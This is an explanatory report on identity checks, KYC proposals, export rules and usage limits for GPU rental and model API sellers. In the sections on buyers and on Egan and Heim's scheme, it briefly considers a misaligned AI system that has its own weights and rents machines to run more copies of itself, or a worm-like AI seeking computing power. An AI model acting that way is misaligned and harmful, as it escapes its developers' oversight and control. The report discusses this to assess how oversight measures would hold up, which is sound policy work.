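# Customer identity checks and usage limits for GPU rental and model APIs

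## How accelerators and model inference are sold

Customer identity checks and usage limits help sellers of AI computing power control who buys from them and how much. Almost anyone with a payment card can rent the hardware that runs AI models by the hour, or even by the second, or pay a company for the output of a model that the company runs itself. Sellers already check and cap their customers to collect bills, catch fraud and share out scarce machines. A newer question is whether the same measures could also prevent unidentifiable people, and software that nobody controls, from running large amounts of AI work. The answer depends a good deal on who is selling.

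A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, and running it to get output is called inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word, and each token takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. The chip that does this arithmetic is called an accelerator and is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). A node is one computer in a data centre and may hold several accelerators. Operators link nodes into clusters for work that is too big for one node. A buyer's inference capacity is the amount of model output the buyer can get per unit of time, which can be measured in tokens per minute or in accelerators running at once.

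Some developers, including Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, have published the weights of models for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers. A hosted model is one that a seller runs and that customers' software can send requests to over the internet, through an interface called a model API. Many companies host open-weight models for customers who would rather not run them.

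### Two routes to inference capacity

Customers can get inference capacity by renting machines to run model weights they already have, or by buying output from a hosted model. Customers who rent machines choose the type and number of accelerators, copy the weights over, install the software that serves the model, and pay for the time. Customers who use a hosted model send prompts, get responses, and pay by the token. They need no weights and very little engineering, but they can use only the models the seller offers, under the seller's rules.

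Policy research is also divided between machine rental and model access. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that firms renting out machines should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, serving as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Their definition of a "compute provider" excludes services that only sell access to ready-made models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, covers these services, classifying twenty ways to govern inference and drawing on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

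### What a seller of machine time can see and stop

Large clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), rent out accelerators alongside storage, databases and other services. Specialist GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave, concentrate on the accelerators. Both run the machines they rent out, whereas a peer-to-peer marketplace such as Vast.ai lists machines that belong to other people, called hosts, who range from individuals with one gaming PC to professional data centres. Each host sets a price, and the renter gets sole use of the GPUs, nearly always inside a container, a software wrapper that keeps one customer's programs apart from another's. Vast.ai claims that its marketplace cuts costs by a factor of about three to five. Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, that Vast.ai generally shows renters the underlying provider's country but not its name.

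The information these sellers have about their customers is fairly well documented. Heim and colleagues compiled an inventory of it from conversations with providers and from the privacy policies of firms including AWS, CoreWeave and Lambda.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses, device identifiers | Yes | Much of it |
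| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node readings | How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| The work itself | Code, data, settings | Typically no, by design | No record to falsify |

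A provider knows how much computing it has sold with much more certainty than it knows who bought it. Billing records set an upper limit on the work a customer can have done, which is the computing power of the rented machines multiplied by the rental time. Cluster and node readings give a rough idea of the kind of work. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference with data they already have, and they cite classifiers that told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this accuracy would hold in a working data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves on a small number of hardware set-ups. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each alarm goes to a regulator. A classifier that recognises an architecture also does not reveal whose weights are running or what the model is writing.

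Some cloud providers have deliberately limited their own access to customer data. AWS says the servers that host its rented machines give employees no way to log in, read a customer's memory or read a customer's encrypted storage. It says maintenance staff use a limited set of logged commands, none of which expose customer data. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, engineers sometimes cannot diagnose a fault on the machine where it occurs.

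The marketplace promises renters less privacy. Containers separate renters from one another, but the host owns the machine. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, from Vast.ai, argues that hosts have little incentive to look at a renter's data, because verified status takes time to earn, misuse would damage their reputation, and finding anything valuable costs money. Vast.ai also has a data protection agreement. These are reasons to expect hosts to behave well, but they could still look. A hobbyist host may be able to see more of a renter's work than Amazon can, while the marketplace holds the renter's account.

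Providers can cut off a customer much more easily than they can inspect what the customer is running. A provider controls its machines both physically and through software, so it can shut out an account, which Heim and colleagues rate as "highly feasible" and already in wide use. They judged in 2024 that no provider could block a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. A provider that learned stolen weights were running in its data centres would still have to work out which account to close. Once cut off, the customer may well have another copy of the weights and can run it with another provider or on a machine at home. Ansari points out that there is no shared monitoring of any kind for an open-weight model on a private computer.

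### What a seller of output can see and stop

A seller of hosted inference runs the model itself, so every prompt and response normally passes through its systems in readable form. The simplest example is a model developer's own API, such as OpenAI's. Ansari finds that all four sellers in his survey meter the tokens in each request and tie requests to an authenticated account. He notes that this authentication identifies the account that sent a request but falls short of the full identity check a bank would make.

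Sellers differ more in how long they keep prompts and responses. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of its automatic classifiers. Customers with prior approval can have their content left out of the logs, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. Under the strictest option, Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, except images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

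Zero data retention makes safety monitoring harder. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across many interactions, while the safety systems then compatible with zero retention judged each interaction separately. A seller using such systems can refuse a dangerous request but has trouble noticing a project spread over a thousand harmless-looking ones. In August 2026, OpenAI began testing a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic instead requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they want to use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

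Some sellers of hosted models cannot see any of the text their customers send or receive. Cohere explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that it cannot read prompts or responses because the service decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, an area isolated by the hardware, with keys that never reach Cohere. Such a service is closer to a rented machine than to an ordinary API in what it reveals to the seller.

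A company that hosts a model has finer controls than one that rents out GPUs. It can refuse a single request, block an output, lower an account's limits, suspend the account, or withdraw a model from everyone. Ansari describes Anthropic's documented sequence as throttling, then suspension, then termination. A customer who loses access to a model with unpublished weights loses the model altogether, but if the weights are public, another host may offer the same one. These controls work because the customer has to use the model through the host. Ansari rates seventeen of his twenty mechanisms inadequate, and none adequate, against a state-level adversary that runs models on its own infrastructure.

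Routing platforms add a layer between buyer and host. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, OpenRouter customers use one prepaid balance to buy output from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and others, and the platform switches to a different provider when one goes down. OpenRouter stores the token counts and timing of each request. By default it does not store prompts and responses, except for suspected child abuse material and on certain "Safety Retention" endpoints, where either it or the provider may keep them to prevent abuse. Each provider behind the platform has its own rules on logging and retention. The company running the model may therefore have the text of a request, while the routing platform knows which account paid for it. Routing platforms operate openly and by agreement, unlike resellers who pass on access without the original seller's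 permission.

### Accounts, customers, users and accountable owners

It is easy to speak of "the customer" and mean several different parties. Take a hotel chain that sets up a subsidiary, with no staff or assets of its own, to run a booking assistant. The subsidiary signs the contract with the model developer, and so the subsidiary is the customer. It opens two accounts, one for testing and one for live service, each with its own credentials and spending cap. A traveller who asks the assistant for a late checkout is the user, and she has probably never heard of the model developer. If the live account starts requesting malicious code by the thousand, the party that can be found and made to answer for it is the hotel chain. That is the accountable owner. (Behind the chain there may be a majority shareholder, the beneficial owner, meaning the natural person who in the end owns or controls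 a customer that is a company.)

An account's customer, user and accountable owner often coincide, or nearly do. For example, a student who buys API credit for her own coursework is all three. Problems arise when they differ, because sellers know much more about some of them than others. The account is the seller's own record, so the seller knows everything about it. The customer is whoever the sign-up form names, whether or not the seller has checked that name. Sellers mostly can't see the users of a customer's product, which is why OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for their users. A seller can also meter every token an account uses without knowing who, if anyone, is accountable for it.

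### Four measures and two buyers

Sellers can use four kinds of measures. Identity checks establish who a customer is, and range from confirming an email address to collecting company documents and the name of the beneficial owner. Some laws and proposals would make these know-your-customer (KYC) checks mandatory. Payment checks test whether a card or bank account is genuine and belongs to the person using it. Usage limits cap what one account can consume, measured in requests or tokens per minute, machines running at once, or spending per month. Account screening continues after sign-up to detect fraud, links between accounts and forbidden uses.

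How well identity checks and usage limits work depends on whom they are meant to hold back. A buyer who wants a lot of inference capacity and wants to stay anonymous could, in principle, either use a hosted model or rent a machine. The seller of a hosted model can usually see her prompts, whereas the seller of a rented machine sees little beyond what she entered at sign-up and how many hours she used.

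The other buyer is software that acts with no accountable owner. Ansari notes that hosted models receive a high volume of requests, often generated by programs, and Vast.ai supplies tools with which a script can find and rent machines. Nearly all of these programs work for a firm or person who would have to answer for them. The most worrying exception is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, that has obtained a copy of its own weights. It could buy the output of other models through a hosted API. To run more copies of itself it would need machines, and sellers see less of what their customers do when they rent out machines than when they sell in any other way. For either buyer, the practical question is how much capacity it could put together, and at what price, before one of the four measures stopped it.

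## What laws and proposals ask sellers to know about customers

Companies that rent out accelerators or sell model output mostly decide for themselves how much to find out about their customers. Governments require banks to find out much more, and since 2021 US officials and researchers have tried to apply the same approach to cloud computing. They were mainly concerned with foreign hackers and with Chinese companies training powerful models on American chips. Most of the schemes are poorly suited to anonymous buyers who only want to run an existing model.

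### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is an early, fairly detailed plan. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI hardware. The US had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese firms could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on these rentals because they expected it to reduce American firms' market share and speed up China's efforts to do without American suppliers. They preferred supervised rentals, since a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time but nobody can recall an exported one.

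Egan and Heim define the scheme's threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations, which providers can calculate from the chip type and the hours billed. The suggested starting point is roughly the computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the threshold would have covered only a handful of projects. Government and industry would revise it regularly, partly because better algorithms get the same result from less computing.

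Providers would keep a running count for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because a buyer at this scale needs thousands of connected GPUs and normally has to negotiate with a sales team.

The checks resemble those at a bank. The provider would ask a company for its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would ask for the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner. It would check the answers against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. It would keep records of whom it served and whom it turned away.

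Providers would keep most of this information and report to the government only when a customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest criteria such as a listing under US sanctions or export controls, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than leading models use. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. It would also need to be willing to fine providers. Egan and Heim note that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

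In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They want measures to ensure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. The idea is sensible, but such a program would probably stay below their threshold, since it is unlikely to begin with an order worth tens of millions of dollars. They later suggest light identity checks for all cloud customers, with the full investigation reserved for those near the threshold. This fits the case better, because a self-copying program would be likely to encounter the light checks.

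### Four jobs for a provider

Egan and Heim then wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* with six other researchers, proposing four roles for providers. As securers, providers would protect their customers' model weights and data from theft and defend large deployments against attack. As record keepers, they would log who used how much computing, so that investigators could trace an incident to a real person or firm. As verifiers, they would check a customer's identity and, within limits, its claims about its work, such as whether a training run was large enough that the developer had to report it. As enforcers, they would restrict or end access. Enforcement could extend beyond training, for example to refusing to run an unlicensed model or disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

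Reporting to the authorities is separate from keeping records, because a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when the law demands it. Heim and colleagues also want the roles to apply inside companies that own their data centres. Otherwise an AI developer could avoid scrutiny by being its own provider.

Heim and colleagues compare providers with airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to some people. Airlines check every passenger, whatever the fare, but the proposal focuses on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, to avoid burdening others.

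### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce published a draft rule that would have covered much smaller customers. It was based on two executive orders. Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed Commerce to make cloud providers verify and record the identity of people opening accounts, as a defence against foreign hackers. President Biden's Order 14110, of October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who used American clouds to train highly capable models.

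The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, was among the opponents who described the draft's terms in comments to the department. The draft applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning any product, including free trials, that provides computing resources on which the customer can run software that is "not predefined". A rented GPU plainly fits this definition, but an ordinary model API probably does not, because the customer sends requests to software that the seller chose and installed.

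Each provider would need a customer identification programme, meaning a written procedure for finding out who is opening an account. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to collect:

- the customer's full legal name, home address and telephone number;
- payment details;
- the same kind of information on any foreign beneficial owner, including anyone with at least 25% of a company;
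- the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account, with times.

Customers would have to report changes in ownership, and providers would have to keep the information accurate. The duties also applied to US resellers and to foreign resellers of American cloud products. A provider that broke the rule risked a civil fine of up to $250,000 per violation and possibly criminal charges. Commerce could exempt a provider that ran an approved anti-abuse programme, but the coalition thought the exemption's conditions might be harder to meet than the identity checks.

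The draft also required providers to report when they knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with abilities that might be useful for hacking. A provider counted as knowing if it was aware of a high probability that this was happening. Commerce planned to publish the technical definition of such a model later. The coalition objected that providers cannot see what customers run, and asked that they be able to rely on a customer's own statement, though a customer with something to hide could lie.

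President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but did not revoke his own 2021 order. An order therefore still seems to authorize the identity checks, but not the training reports. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule, and it is unclear whether it still intends to.

### Renting restricted chips from abroad

Commerce has since acted on the narrower problem that worried Egan and Heim, Chinese firms renting chips they are not allowed to buy. In November 2026 its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It has been in force since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final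 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that give large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. It also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of what a chip can do, summed over all the chips those companies can access. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by TechCrunch that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 accelerators. The total combines capacity in separate data centres if they share work, and includes access through an intermediary.

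The rule gives chip exporters a reason to ask how well data centres check their customers. An exporter that wants to show it did not know of a forbidden use should hold records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has a warning sign that it must resolve before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as going further, so that the regulator will presume the exporter knew of a violation. A data centre that already provides a service covered by the rule has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wishes to continue, and one that starts later needs authorisation.

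The rule seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents machines in Virginia, because no chip leaves the United States. Commerce's 2024 draft was aimed at that kind of sale. If both were in force, each would cover much of what the other misses.

The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The bureau now says its rules have forbidden many such rentals since October 2023, when it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks this claim, noting that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing.

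The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the bureau regulate and license remote use of controlled items and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. The Senate had not passed the House bill by mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

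The bill mostly grants authority to make rules about cloud customers rather than setting those rules itself. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, analysts at JPMorgan think it could lead US authorities to make Asian cloud providers verify their customers and obtain licences. Nvidia has already indicated that it will not sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to CNBC's sources in a report relayed by ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The threshold matches an existing export rule, under which the bureau treats a company as a data centre's primary remote user if the company takes more than 50% of the computing.

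### Running a finished model

Few of these measures would stop an anonymous buyer who already has a model's weights from running it on a large scale. Egan and Heim explicitly exclude inference. The reports in the 2024 draft depended on training, as did a warning from May 2025, in which Commerce told suppliers of cloud providers that training AI models for companies based in China or another country under arms embargo was a red flag. That policy, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, concerned possible weapons and military-intelligence uses.

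| Measure | Standing | Customers it concerns | What sets it off | Would running a finished model set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's full checks | Proposal, 2023 | Any company near the threshold | Total computing, at about the level of GPT-4's training | Not by design, and in practice only at very large scale |
| Commerce's draft: identity checks | Apparently never final | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | Opening an account | Yes on a rented machine, probably not through a model API |
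| Commerce's draft: reports | Order behind it revoked in 2025 | Foreign customers | Training certain large models | No |
| Remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Companies based in, or with a parent in, China and certain other countries | More than about 750 H100s' worth of capacity abroad | Yes, above that size |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules |

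Egan and Heim's starting threshold would let a customer use a lot of computing before the main part of their scheme required the provider to ask who she was. OpenAI never published how much computing went into GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At those figures, someone running a hundred H100s, a large number for an individual, would need more than six years of nonstop use to reach the threshold.

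A training threshold counts total computation, while inference capacity is a rate. The important fact about the buyer with a hundred machines is how fast she can produce output, and a running total reveals little about that until very late. The remote-access rule is better designed because it measures the computing power available at once, regardless of what the chips are doing. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided that the exporter notifies the bureau. However, the rule sets no limit for customers with no link to China or the other listed countries. It also makes little sense for a program with no owner, since such a program has no headquarters.

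Training was a natural place to start. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use very little computing and a few to use an enormous amount, with hardly anyone in between. This is plausible for the largest training runs, which need thousands of closely connected GPUs. Inference has no such gap in the middle, because copies of a model can run independently, each on a machine just big enough to hold it. A buyer can add copies one at a time and run them in different data centres or countries. Adding up one customer's computing across several providers is possible in principle, but Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law might restrict the information sharing this requires.

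The ongoing monitoring that Egan and Heim propose wouldn't help much either. They want providers to notice when a customer's use differs from the stated purpose, for example when usage patterns suggest training instead of deployment. If a customer says she is running a model and is doing so, there is no difference to notice.

Model APIs make the mismatch worse because, as Ansari notes, programs send so many of the requests. A sales team can spend a week checking the owners of a company that is about to spend $50 million, but no one can do that for a script that sends ten thousand requests an hour, each worth a fraction of a cent. Any check therefore has to apply to the account, which may spend very little. Commerce estimated in 2024 that one identity check would cost a provider about $39, more than many people's first purchase of API credit.

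### The hosting industry's objections

The coalition thought that $39 was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks, which spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days, compared with the department's estimate of 20 minutes. Banks are a doubtful guide because they review large corporate clients as well as people opening simple accounts, and a cloud provider could presumably do a less thorough check on someone renting a single GPU. The coalition has better evidence on fixed costs. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a programme, which would be a much heavier burden for a small host than for Amazon.

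The two sides also disagree about how many firms the rule would reach. Commerce's low estimate was 25 providers. The coalition points to a census category for hosting and data processing with more than 17,000 firms, and argues that the rule's definition was vague enough to include blogging platforms and cloud storage. It also doubts that providers could limit the checks to foreigners, because they would have to verify Americans too in order to know which customers are foreign. The risk of heavy fines would also lead them to ask for more information rather than less.

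Egan and Heim respond to concerns about cost by arguing that very few firms would be involved. Only a few providers have enough accelerators to take a customer past the proposed threshold, and these are rich companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Customers of that size already have their ownership documents ready because their banks ask for them.

On privacy, the coalition argues that law-abiding people have good reasons not to hand over their names and addresses. It is especially worried about people living under repressive governments, who may rely on anonymous services and would count as foreign customers. Providers would also have to store sensitive documents for years. Egan and Heim stress that their scheme would not require providers to look at customers' code or data, since chip-hours are already on the bill. But the coalition is mainly worried about customers having to identify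 themselves, and Egan and Heim would collect more identifying information than the Commerce draft did, including dates of birth and government identity numbers. They would collect it from the owners and managers of only a few companies with very large budgets, so the overall intrusion would be much smaller.

The coalition also predicts that buyers would move to foreign providers with no paperwork and lower costs, some of them less secure or more open to pressure from hostile governments. Egan and Heim largely accept this for the long run. They expect a US scheme to have worldwide effect at first, because American companies dominate cloud computing, and they recommend using that time to persuade other countries to adopt the same checks. If persuasion failed, the United States could threaten to withhold chips. The remote-access rule uses the same leverage in a limited way, because a foreign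 data centre operator that knows nothing about its customers may now find it hard to buy advanced American hardware.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that identity checks would not work. The coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in September 2023 that checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure. The committee expected the market in false identities to grow to meet demand. But it acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the trade-offs, so its judgement, like the opposite one, rests on experience and reasoning. The committee was also thinking of hackers, who often need only a small server for a short time. Someone who wants hundreds of accelerators for months has to keep an account and a payment method working for much longer.

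The coalition adds that providers already use automated tools to look for unusual account behaviour and employ teams of investigators, without requiring identity documents. It fears that compliance work would take money away from these efforts. This is a fair argument for comparing monitoring and identity checks by their results. However, monitoring does not tell a provider who was responsible for an abusive account it has closed.

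Egan and Heim's replies on cost and privacy depend on a very high threshold. Lowering it enough to catch a buyer with a hundred accelerators would bring many more providers and customers under the scheme. At a threshold of a single rented GPU or a few dollars of API credit, the coalition's objections would apply nearly in full. For rented machines, a reasonable compromise might be a threshold of dozens or hundreds of accelerators running at once. This would spare students and hobbyists and apply as soon as a buyer reached that number, but it would still miss a buyer who split the order among enough sellers.

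### Requirements outside the United States

In 2023, Egan and Heim looked for governments that might support their scheme. They found governments at various stages of writing AI policy but described no equivalent scheme. The European Union's draft AI Act did not yet tie any requirement to the amount of computing used. Japan saw no need for more regulation, and Britain was wary of burdening companies. Canada had a bill before Parliament, and Australia was consulting the public.

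The remote-access rule has since put indirect pressure on data centres in other countries to check their customers, whatever local law requires. It also made exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil subject to a licence, except when the recipient belongs to an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. These licences cover who receives the hardware, not who rents it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, neither of which identifies customers, according to The Vanguard USA.

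India has come closer to a general duty. In April 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud providers, hosts of virtual servers and VPN services to keep certain customer records for at least five years. The records include validated names, addresses and contact numbers, the purpose of the service, the dates of hire and the customer's ownership pattern. The directions were issued for cybersecurity, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so they set no threshold for computing power and apply to orders of any size.

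## Identity and payment checks at sign-up

India requires providers to keep "validated" names, and sellers elsewhere talk about "verified" accounts. Both words are vague. When someone opens an account, a seller might want to know whether:

- the identity document is real;
- the person presenting it is its holder;
- the company named as the customer exists and has the owners it claims;
- this person or company is the one who will use the account.

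Common identity checks verify an identity document and the person presenting it, and some also confirm that a company exists. They reveal much less about who will use the account, which may stay open for years after a check that takes minutes. If the account is later misused, the seller has the name of the person it checked, but that person may have had little to do with the misuse.

### How a document-and-selfie check works

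Most sellers that check identity documents hire a specialist firm to do it. Hetzner, a German company that rents out servers, some of them with GPUs, uses the Lithuanian firm iDenfy. Anthropic and OpenAI use the American firm Persona. Customers complete the check on a phone or computer, usually within a few minutes.

The applicant starts by photographing a passport, driving licence or identity card. Software identifies the document type, reads the text and compares the design with a stored example. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the database of identity-check vendor iDenfy covers more than 3,000 document types from over 200 countries and territories. Unless a vendor can also query the issuing government's records, it can tell only that the document looks genuine.

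The applicant then takes a selfie, and the software scores how closely the face matches the portrait on the document. The vendor chooses the passing score, and a higher one keeps out more impostors but also fails more genuine document holders. Liveness detection checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, not a printout or a screen. "Active" systems require the person to do something, such as turn their head, while "passive" systems only analyse the image. The vendor then approves or refuses the applicant, or sends the case to a human reviewer, as iDenfy does when it finds irregularities.

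The US Department of Homeland Security tested these steps separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The face-matching test involved 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers (Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*). Ten of the 16 systems met the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). The best of 18 liveness systems accepted none of the attacks (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*). The choice of vendor matters a great deal, since in an earlier round the median system erred on 2% of attacks that used screens and printouts, but one system erred on 88% (Biometric Update).

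Document checking did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of seven systems tested, one met the target for catching fakes, a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, and none met both. The testers used identity documents from Maryland and California, which an American vendor presumably knows better than most of the world's documents. They also kept the vendors anonymous, so a seller cannot look up how its own supplier did.

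This result is awkward because the face match depends on the document check. If the document is forged, even a perfect match does not establish who the person is.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for identity documents in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot to do so and contrasted it with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks users for a copy of a government ID, so the contrast is slightly overstated.

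Most of Anthropic's customers will probably never see its identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a request may appear when someone uses certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. In April, a company spokesperson described the check more narrowly, as a response to a small number of cases of apparent fraud or abuse (Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*). In June, when Anthropic announced a new privacy policy that would take effect on 8 July, another spokesperson said the requests concerned a small group of accounts that the company had flagged but not banned, and were meant to let those users appeal instead of losing their accounts (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). Used this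 way, the check serves more as an appeal for users already under suspicion than as a sign-up requirement.

Anthropic accepts original, physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It refuses photocopies, screenshots, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents. The user may also have to take a live selfie. Persona collects and keeps the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep them and can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. An earlier version of Anthropic's instructions warned that the company might ban an account after verification because the user was under 18 or had signed up from an unsupported location, so the check also helps to enforce age and location rules.

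Anthropic requires someone verifying a company to provide the company's legal name, address and registration number, along with their own ID. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar procedure, in which OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official business documents, the intended use, and evidence that the applicant is allowed to act for the company. It may check these against registration or tax records. Neither company says it asks for the names of beneficial owners. A reviewer can use a registration number to find ownership records in countries that publish them, but this falls well short of the questions Egan and Heim wanted providers to ask.

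OpenAI introduced its verification for organisations in April 2025, as a condition for using some advanced models through its API (Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025)). Each individual can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access. A buyer who wanted fifty verified accounts to get more capacity would therefore need fifty people or fifty borrowed identities.

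OpenAI's verification controls which models and features a customer can use. Customers who fail it, or never attempt it, can keep using whatever they already had, and it does not stop them from buying more usage of the models and features that don't require it.

### Identity checks for cybersecurity work

OpenAI is stricter with customers who want help with cybersecurity. Its models normally refuse many requests that could help an attacker, which also hinders people who defend networks. In February 2026 OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to users who passed an automated identity check, and it later added tiers for those willing to prove they were defenders (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). The programme is now part of the Daybreak product line.

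Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals applying for this access must pass government ID and know-your-customer checks, and that Persona also looks at signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Approved individuals get Daybreak Blue, under which some models refuse less often. OpenAI normally reserves Daybreak Red, which extends to specialised cyber models, for approved organisations. It warns that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval.

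These rules also go furthest towards establishing who actually uses an account. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to protect their logins with a physical security key. According to Biometric Update, the identity check connects a person to the account once, whereas the key makes it much harder for anyone else to log in later with a stolen password. An organisation can instead state that its own login system resists phishing, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. The organisation's administrators choose which staff and projects get access. Requests to the GPT-6 Cyber model must come from approved internet addresses, and OpenAI forbids members to resell their access or offer it to outside users.

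A member can still give someone else the security key or type in that person's questions. The ban on resale gives OpenAI a reason to close the account, but only if it finds out. OpenAI also had to withdraw Daybreak Blue from some individuals after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and invited them to apply again.

### What companies that rent out machines ask for

Hetzner's arrangement with iDenfy dates from March 2026. iDenfy (2026) announced that new Hetzner customers "can" verify their identity during sign-up, which does not mean that all of them must. According to Hetzner's *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024, revised July 2026), the company may ask customers to verify themselves before it processes an order. They can usually choose between providing a copy of a government ID and making an advance payment with their own credit card.

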